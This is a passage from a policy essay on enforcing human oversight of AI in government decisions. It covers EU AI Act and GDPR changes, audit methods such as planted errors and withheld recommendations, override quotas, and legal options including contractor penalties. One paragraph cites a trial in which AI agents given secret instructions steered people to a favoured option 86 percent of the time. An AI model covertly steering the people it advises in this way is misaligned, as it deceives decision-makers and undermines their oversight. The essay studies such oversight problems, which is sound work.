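The AI Act's requirements for human oversight have produced no comparable record, because the main duties for high-risk systems, due to apply from 2 August 2026, have been postponed. On 7 May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date for the listed uses, which include public benefits, policing and migration, to 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* (2026) explains that the delay should allow time to finish technical standards and other support tools, many of which are behind schedule. When it was published, Parliament and the Council still had to formally adopt the deal, which the law firm expected them to do before August.

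The same deal kept a safeguard requiring providers to register a listed system in an EU database even if they consider it exempt under Article 6(3). Regulators will have a list of the systems that providers claim don't materially influence decisions, and can ask for the reasons. Nobody in New York has such a list of employers. Registration won't reveal whether officials rely on an exempt system more than its provider intended, but it gives inspectors a starting point.

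Article 22 of the GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The proposal would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank could then automate loan decisions without having to show that its staff couldn't make them.

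The proposal would change less for government decisions, because officials mostly rely on the separate exception for decisions authorised by law, which would remain. The word "solely" would also remain, and so would the dispute over when a human's part in a decision is large enough to count. The broader privacy changes were still contested in 2026. MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft report in the European Parliament would strengthen privacy protections and remove some of the measures meant to make compliance easier.

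## Whether a ban can be enforced, and by what means

Regulators' poor record so far may only mean that the laws are new and the agencies weak. But there is also an argument that no regulator could enforce a ban on AI holding executive power, however much money and staff it had:

1. A ban on AI holding power matters only if it applies to whoever decides in practice.
2. An official who defers to an AI system passes the decision to it.
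3. Nobody can observe deference in a single case.
4. Nobody can enforce a rule without being able to observe when someone breaks it.
5. Therefore, nobody can enforce a ban that matters.

### Testing the premises

A ban on appointing AI may be worth having even if officials obey a chatbot. Voters can remove a mayor who does this, and the next mayor can stop using the chatbot on the first day. Residents can also sue a human office-holder, and prosecutors can charge one.

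These are real benefits, but supporters of such bans usually promise more. Krell told NPR that the California amendment was meant to "preserve the primacy of human decision making", and a law that leaves officials free to obey a chatbot doesn't do that. The first premise is therefore true if a ban is meant to ensure that people make the decisions, but not if it is only meant to ensure that a person answers for them.

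Many people would say that an official who follows good advice still makes the decision herself, just as a patient who takes the pills her doctor recommends has decided to take them. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives this view some support. It distinguishes a person who acts as a "gate", without whom a process can't produce a decision, from one who acts as a "switch" and can only interrupt a process that would otherwise run by itself. An official whose signature the law requires is a gate, "however routine" her approval.

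But her signature may determine only that there is an order, not what it says. If she would have signed a refusal as readily as an approval, the system determined which one the claimant got. This is consistent with Baum and Laux's view that a person in the right position also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it, and that two people in the same position can differ in whether they form their judgement independently of the system or through it.

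The objection is more convincing when the official has chosen a policy of relying on a tested system, much as the Audit Commission chose to rely on another inspectorate's ratings. But she has then decided how the office will handle a class of claims, not the outcome of this one.

The second premise is therefore too broad. An official hands a decision to the system if she would have adopted the opposite recommendation just as readily, but she still makes the decision herself if she checks the system's reasons and would have rejected bad ones.

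Deference sometimes leaves evidence in a single case. In *Lavender*, the Minister of Housing described his deference in a letter. In October 2026, South Korea's President Lee Jae Myung cited Google's Gemini to support letting the heads of investigative agencies attend Cabinet meetings. Opposition politicians objected that AI answers should not guide government decisions. A log could show that an official approved a 60-page file four seconds after opening it.

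Yet Lee may have held that view before anyone asked Gemini, and an official who knows about the log can leave the file open for 20 minutes without reading it. Even a perfect record of what she did wouldn't show whether she deferred, because that depends on what she would have done if the recommendation had been different. In the United States, *Morgan* usually prevents anyone from asking her. So the third premise is true unless the official confesses or is very careless.

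The argument fails because deference that nobody can observe in a single case may still be observable across many. Airports have the same problem with bag screeners. If a screener misses a knife, usually nobody finds out. Many airports therefore project images of weapons onto the X-ray images of real bags and count how many the screener finds, and the European Union requires extra training for screeners who score too low. Regulators can enforce this standard without knowing how carefully a screener looked at any particular bag.

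Auditors can measure deference across many cases in a similar way, but they can't tell a particular claimant whether an official really considered her claim. The argument therefore works against a ban that voids individual decisions, as Krell's amendment would void laws, and against a ban on deference in decisions that are rarely made. It fails against a rule that sets a standard for a whole office and lets a regulator test whether the office meets it.

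### Ways to audit an office

An auditor can measure how much a system's advice changes an office's decisions by withholding the advice from a random share of files, as researchers did in Dane County and Utah, or by varying it at random. The auditor then compares the decisions made under each condition.

Suppose officials refuse 38 percent of 500 claims when they see the recommendation and 30 percent of another 500 when they don't. The difference is eight percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about two to 14. Intervals calculated this way contain the true figure 95 percent of the time. The advice is evidently causing extra refusals, but the test doesn't show whether these are mistakes or correct refusals of invalid claims that officials used to miss.

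The totals can also hide influence. If the advice causes 40 extra refusals and prevents 40 others, the refusal rate stays the same. The system should produce a recommendation for every file, including those where officials don't see it. The auditor can then compare decisions made with and without the advice, separately for files the system recommended refusing and files it recommended approving.

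If a system turns a score into a recommendation at a fixed cut-off, the auditor can compare cases just above and just below it. For example, a system might recommend refusing claimants who score 50 or more. Claimants who score 49 and 51 are nearly alike, so if officials refuse far more people at 51 than at 49, the recommendation is probably the reason. The studies of Virginia and Kentucky used this method. It works on old records, so a regulator could apply it to an office that would not agree to an experiment.

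The comparison shows only what happens near the cut-off, and officials might defer much more when a claimant scores 90. It gives the wrong answer if another rule changes at the same score, or if staff adjust their answers to get a claimant over the cut-off. It also doesn't work for a chatbot that writes a paragraph of advice, because there is no cut-off.

Neither method shows whether officials catch mistakes, but an auditor can test this by planting some. The auditor changes the AI's recommendation in certain files so that it contradicts the evidence, mixes these files with ordinary work, and intercepts the resulting decisions before a letter goes out or a payment stops.

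Suppose the auditor plants 200 errors and officials catch 120, a catch rate of 60 percent. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 6.8, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 53 to 67 percent. The office would pass if the law required a catch rate of 50 percent and fail if it required 70 percent. If the law required 65 percent, the audit would be too small to determine whether the office met the standard.

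The interval assumes that the 200 results are independent. It should be wider if a few officials are responsible for most of the misses. If the system makes 2,500 real mistakes a year and officials catch them at the same rate, about 1,000 get through, with a range of 830 to 1,170. The real number could well be higher, since planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

The auditor needs two other figures to interpret a catch rate. The first is how often officials reject correct recommendations, because an official who rejects 60 percent of all recommendations at random will also catch about 60 percent of the errors. The second is how often officials decide correctly without the AI's advice. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software testing, recommends a similar comparison, measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch without the AI. If officials working alone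 get 60 percent of the 200 files right, the wrong advice did no harm on balance and they need better training in the rules. If they get 90 percent right, the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points.

The best evidence that planted errors measure real performance comes from airports. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected threat images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of these images were more likely to catch people the airport had sent through with real prohibited items. An earlier study found a modest correlation of this kind in one dataset and none in another.

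Buser and colleagues found that after about 100 images per screener, a score was reliable enough for a rough ranking, with a reliability of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Testing experts recommend higher reliability, ideally above 0.9, when a result has consequences for the person tested. By the formula that Buser and colleagues used, reaching 0.9 would take nearly 400 images.

The airport aimed to project an image of a weapon onto 2.9 percent of bags. At that rate, an official with 40 files a day would need about 86 working days to receive 100 planted errors, and about a year and a half to receive 400. In a team of 20 officials, the 200 errors in the example would come to only ten each, so planted errors are much better for judging an office than for disciplining one person in it.

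Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose similar tests for people who supervise AI agents at AI companies. They note that American clinical laboratories must already process samples whose results only the examiners know. They also warn that such tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch in normal work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

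People are worse at spotting things that rarely appear, and airports add images of weapons to X-ray scans partly to keep screeners alert. An office could similarly plant errors in the AI's advice all year round to make its officials more careful, but the results would then be little guide to how officials perform in offices that don't.

A conscientious official may also discover the test by telephoning an invented claimant's employer. The auditor can avoid this by planting the wrong recommendation in a genuine file, but then a real person will suffer if the auditor fails to intercept the decision. If the system recommends air strikes, auditors should run the test only in a simulation.

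Logs of how long officials spend on each file and which documents they open cost much less and cover every file. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes that the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers and users to keep those logs for at least six months. A postponement of these requirements to December 2027 for uses such as public benefits became law on 27 July 2026. An inspector may still need a separate record to see which attachments an official opened.

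Logs can show that an official did not review a file, for example if she spent four seconds on 60 pages, but they can't show that an official thought about a file or would have resisted a different recommendation.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, wants records of reasons too. Its *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* tells organisations to analyse how often and why reviewers accept or reject an AI system's output. Like the EU's guidelines, it warns that routine agreement without a genuine assessment may count as solely automated decision-making. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. For example, a second official could decide the same files without seeing the recommendation.

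### Decisions that a cabinet makes once

All these audits need many similar cases. A welfare office decides thousands of claims under the same rules, but a cabinet might decide only once in ten years whether to rescue a large bank. With only one case, an auditor can't withhold advice from half the cases or compare those on either side of a cut-off, and a log shows only how long the ministers met.

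Planting errors would work no better. If an auditor slipped ten flawed proposals into a year of cabinet papers and ministers caught six, the 95 percent interval for their detection rate would run from about 31 to 83 percent. The auditor would also be deceiving ministers, and a false proposal to rescue a bank could leak and start a panic before anyone intercepted it.

Pistillo and colleagues nevertheless suggest planting flawed proposals to test how AI companies make their most important decisions, such as whether to deploy a new model. In a trial they cite, AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86 percent of the time. That is worrying, but it doesn't show how many would have chosen the same option anyway. Planting proposals in a company would have the same problem as in a cabinet, because a company makes few such decisions and each executive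 would see only a handful of planted proposals.

Ministers could practise on invented crises, where an auditor can safely vary the advice. Each minister could also write down a view before seeing the AI's recommendation. These measures would probably help, but people may behave differently in an exercise, and a minister who changes her written view may have heard a good argument. For real decisions, investigators would have to rely mainly on the prompts, the advice and the minutes, and judge each case as a court would.

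### Why requiring overrides would cause mistakes

A regulator might try to avoid all this measurement by requiring officials to override the system now and then. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* comes close to this idea when it states that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing". That claim is too strong, because even an official who reviews carefully may be unable to tell wrong recommendations from right ones.

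Suppose a system is wrong in 20 of 1,000 files, and the law requires officials to override at least 5 percent of its recommendations, or 50 files. Even if they find all 20 mistakes, the other 30 overrides will replace right answers with wrong ones, so the office makes 30 mistakes instead of 20. If they choose the files at random, they will on average correct one mistake and add 49, for a total of 68. The more accurate the system is, the more errors officials must introduce to meet the quota.

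Research on people working with AI suggests that this is a practical danger. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, which found that people and AI together generally did worse than whichever of them was better alone. Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better, though adding the AI helped when the person was better. The combination may still have beaten people working alone, so the review doesn't support taking AI away from officials, but it does give reason to doubt that a human check on a very accurate system will reduce mistakes.

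A standard based on planted errors does not require officials to override correct advice, because the auditor knows each planted recommendation is wrong. It can still do harm if the regulator looks only at the catch rate. Suppose officials catch 12 of the system's 20 real mistakes but also reject 5 percent of its 980 correct recommendations. They let eight mistakes through and add 49, for a total of 57, nearly three times as many as the system would make alone. A regulator who cares about accuracy has to limit wrongful rejections as well.

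### Four ways to write the law

A legislature can choose among at least four kinds of rule, which differ mainly in what an enforcer has to prove.

| Rule | What an enforcer must prove | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bar AI from appointment | Who or what holds the post | Officials who do whatever a system recommends |
| Ban decisive influence | What the official would have done with different advice | Most individual cases, for lack of proof |
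| Require and audit a procedure | Whether the office followed the steps and passed the tests | Officials who follow the steps without thinking |
| Bar AI advice from named decisions | Whether anyone used AI | Secret use, and every decision not named |

A ban on appointing an AI to executive office is easy to enforce because appointments leave public records. It imposes little burden and guarantees that a person is responsible. It does no more than that, because officials could still follow an AI's advice.

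A ban on decisive influence aims at the right target but works badly when applied case by case. Under Krell's amendment, a company might challenge a tax law years after it passed because an old chatbot transcript had turned up, and in the meantime nobody could be sure the law was valid. The ban would also give legislators good reason to hide their use of AI, since disclosing it could help someone overturn the law. NPR names three politicians who have disclosed using AI to draft legislation, including Alexander Kolodin, an Arizona state representative who used ChatGPT for part of a 2024 bill on political deepfakes.

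The ban would be more workable if it applied to an office's decisions as a whole. A regulator could then withhold the AI's recommendations in randomly chosen cases and order changes where the recommendations had too large an effect on the office's decisions. The legislature would have to set the limit on that effect and decide whether the same limit applies to a system that is nearly always right.

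A required procedure gives inspectors something definite to check, but choosing the right thing to check is difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test compliance with the AI Act's oversight duties. With a checklist, an auditor asks whether overseers have had training, know about automation bias and have a stop button. With an empirical test, researchers observe whether overseers detect and correct wrong outputs.

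An office can complete the checklist and still approve everything. Empirical tests come closer to measuring what the law is meant to achieve, but they need expert staff, their results may not carry over from one office to another, and someone has to decide whether to repeat them after every software update. People may also disagree about the right answers to use when testing officials on questions such as fairness. Langer and colleagues suggest using empirical tests where a checklist gives unclear results. But an office that is good at paperwork will produce clear results however little its staff think, so a regulator should also test some offices at random.

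Vague standards make enforcement harder. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the ICO's draft guidance from the same year lists criteria for human review, which must be active rather than token.

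*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which humans appear to have control but don't. It recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers could change outcomes. A law could set standards for this, such as a minimum time per file, a minimum catch rate for planted errors and a maximum rate of wrongful rejections. In an office that handles thousands of similar cases, such a rule seems much easier to enforce than a ban on AI influence.

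A bar on AI advice removes the need to measure influence, because any use breaks the rule. Investigators would look for accounts, purchases and messages showing AI use rather than try to reconstruct what a minister was thinking. The bar makes most sense for a few rare and grave decisions, such as declaring a state of emergency, where the audits don't work.

They wouldn't find everything. A minister can ask a chatbot a question on a private phone, and may read a briefing without knowing that a language model wrote it. The law would also have to define advice, which is where Calo's demand for precision applies most. Counting summaries as advice might force ministers to give up ordinary search engines, but exempting them would still let a model shape a decision by leaving something out.

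The bar may still be worthwhile, because it would prevent a government from openly building something like the UAE's Cabinet AI Adviser for the decisions on the list and judging ministers by how readily they use it. Ministers' private questions to an AI are harder to stop, but they are less likely to lead every minister to rely on the same system. The bar would also deprive ministers of good advice, perhaps including a warning that nobody else had thought of.

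### Justifying a system before anyone uses it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021), a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse by legitimising flawed systems. People are generally unable to supervise algorithms as the rules require, but the promise of supervision makes the algorithms look safe. Agencies and vendors can then adopt a bad system and avoid responsibility for the harm it does.

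Wilson and colleagues take up this argument in *Humanwashing*. The title, modelled on "greenwashing", means describing a system as having a "human in the loop" mainly to make it look good. They point out that the GDPR can reward this because it focuses on solely automated decisions.

Green wants to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the system only with approval. Under such a rule, the Austrian employment service would have needed evidence of how its advisers treated the scores before it made the system compulsory. Three years later, Austria's highest administrative court found that this evidence was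 missing.

Green's proposal allows for cases where human oversight works. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, for example, noticed many of their algorithm's wrong scores, and the county could present such results as evidence. A harder problem is that evidence goes out of date. A trial shows how officials treat a new system. They may check it less after a few thousand correct recommendations, or the vendor may replace the model. Approval in advance would therefore need to expire unless later audits confirmed the results.

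Public approval can also legitimise a flawed system. A city council's vote for such a system after a short hearing protects the agency from blame better than an official's signature does. Green's process would need independent experts and enough time to examine the evidence, and many councils have neither.

Delay also has a downside. If officials get 70 percent of decisions right and would get 90 percent right with the system, they make 200 avoidable mistakes in every 1,000 decisions while they wait for approval. This is a reason to make the review quick, and perhaps to allow small trials before it ends, but an agency that can't show such a gain has little reason to complain about the delay.

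The proposal's main limitation is that it depends on an agency deciding to adopt a system. An official who pastes a claimant's file into a personal chatbot account is using AI without any such decision. When an agency does decide to adopt a system, Green rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, because it has the system, staff and files to run tests that a rejected claimant can't.

### Making contractors pay for failed oversight

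A government that hires a company to check AI output could make the company pay a penalty when its reviewers fail. The penalty would be a sum owed to the government under the contract, not a regulator's fine. Bauer models how large a penalty courts would enforce.

The buyer can't see whether the company keeps capable reviewers, because good and bad reviewers produce the same results while the AI works well. Bauer calls procedure a "poor proxy" for the ability to override a system, since it shows only that someone received training or an assignment. A promise to pay for failures is more informative, because a company with poor reviewers would find it too expensive.

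The payment has to exceed the loss because the buyer can't prove every failure. In Bauer's model, the smallest sufficient payment, as a multiple of the loss, is:

required multiple = 1 / (p × (1 − s))

Here p is the chance of proving a failure when the checker and the AI system share no errors, and s is the fraction by which that chance falls because they rely on the same underlying model and miss the same things. If p is 0.6 and s is zero, the multiple is 1.67, so a loss of £100,000 requires a payment of about £167,000. If s is 0.2, the multiple rises to 2.08.

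Courts might refuse to enforce such sums. Bauer treats American law as limiting the payment to the loss itself, a multiple of 1, which is enough only if the buyer can prove every failure. English courts have been more flexible since the UK Supreme Court's 2015 ruling in *Cavendish v Makdessi*, and reject a clause only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects.

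Bauer assumes that an English court would recognise an interest in human oversight only if contracts of this kind could really distinguish capable companies from the rest. Whether they can depends on how much companies expect the courts to enforce, so the expectation can be self-fulfilling. With the figures Bauer chose for England, an expectation below 1.77 times the loss falls to 1 times the loss, and one above it rises to 4 times.

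Losing insurance can push the market from the higher outcome to the lower one. In January 2026 insurers began to exclude generative AI from some cover. If this keeps the amount companies can pay below 1.77 times a contract's value for long enough, their promises stop being credible, and courts see no interest to protect. Restoring the insurance doesn't restore the old expectation, though chance events might eventually. Bauer checked the logic behind this irreversibility with the proof checker Lean, so any doubt concerns the assumptions.

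Those assumptions are large. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised human oversight as a legitimate interest, and concedes that a single ruling against it would leave England with a multiple of 1. The 1.77 figure is an illustration based on chosen values, not a measurement. Bauer also runs a firm that advises companies on compliance.

The model describes companies that sell human review, so it covers only part of what a ban on AI holding power is meant to address. In the United States, contractors are already barred from making inherently governmental decisions. Bauer observes that English courts apply their test to sums owed for breaking a contract, not to terms that adjust the price. An agency that buys review services could therefore pay a basic fee plus an amount that rises with the catch rate on planted errors and falls with wrongful rejections. It would already know which recommendations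 were wrong, so it wouldn't have to prove a failure in court. A similar bonus for individual officials would be harder to justify, because scoring each official reliably might take nearly 400 planted errors.
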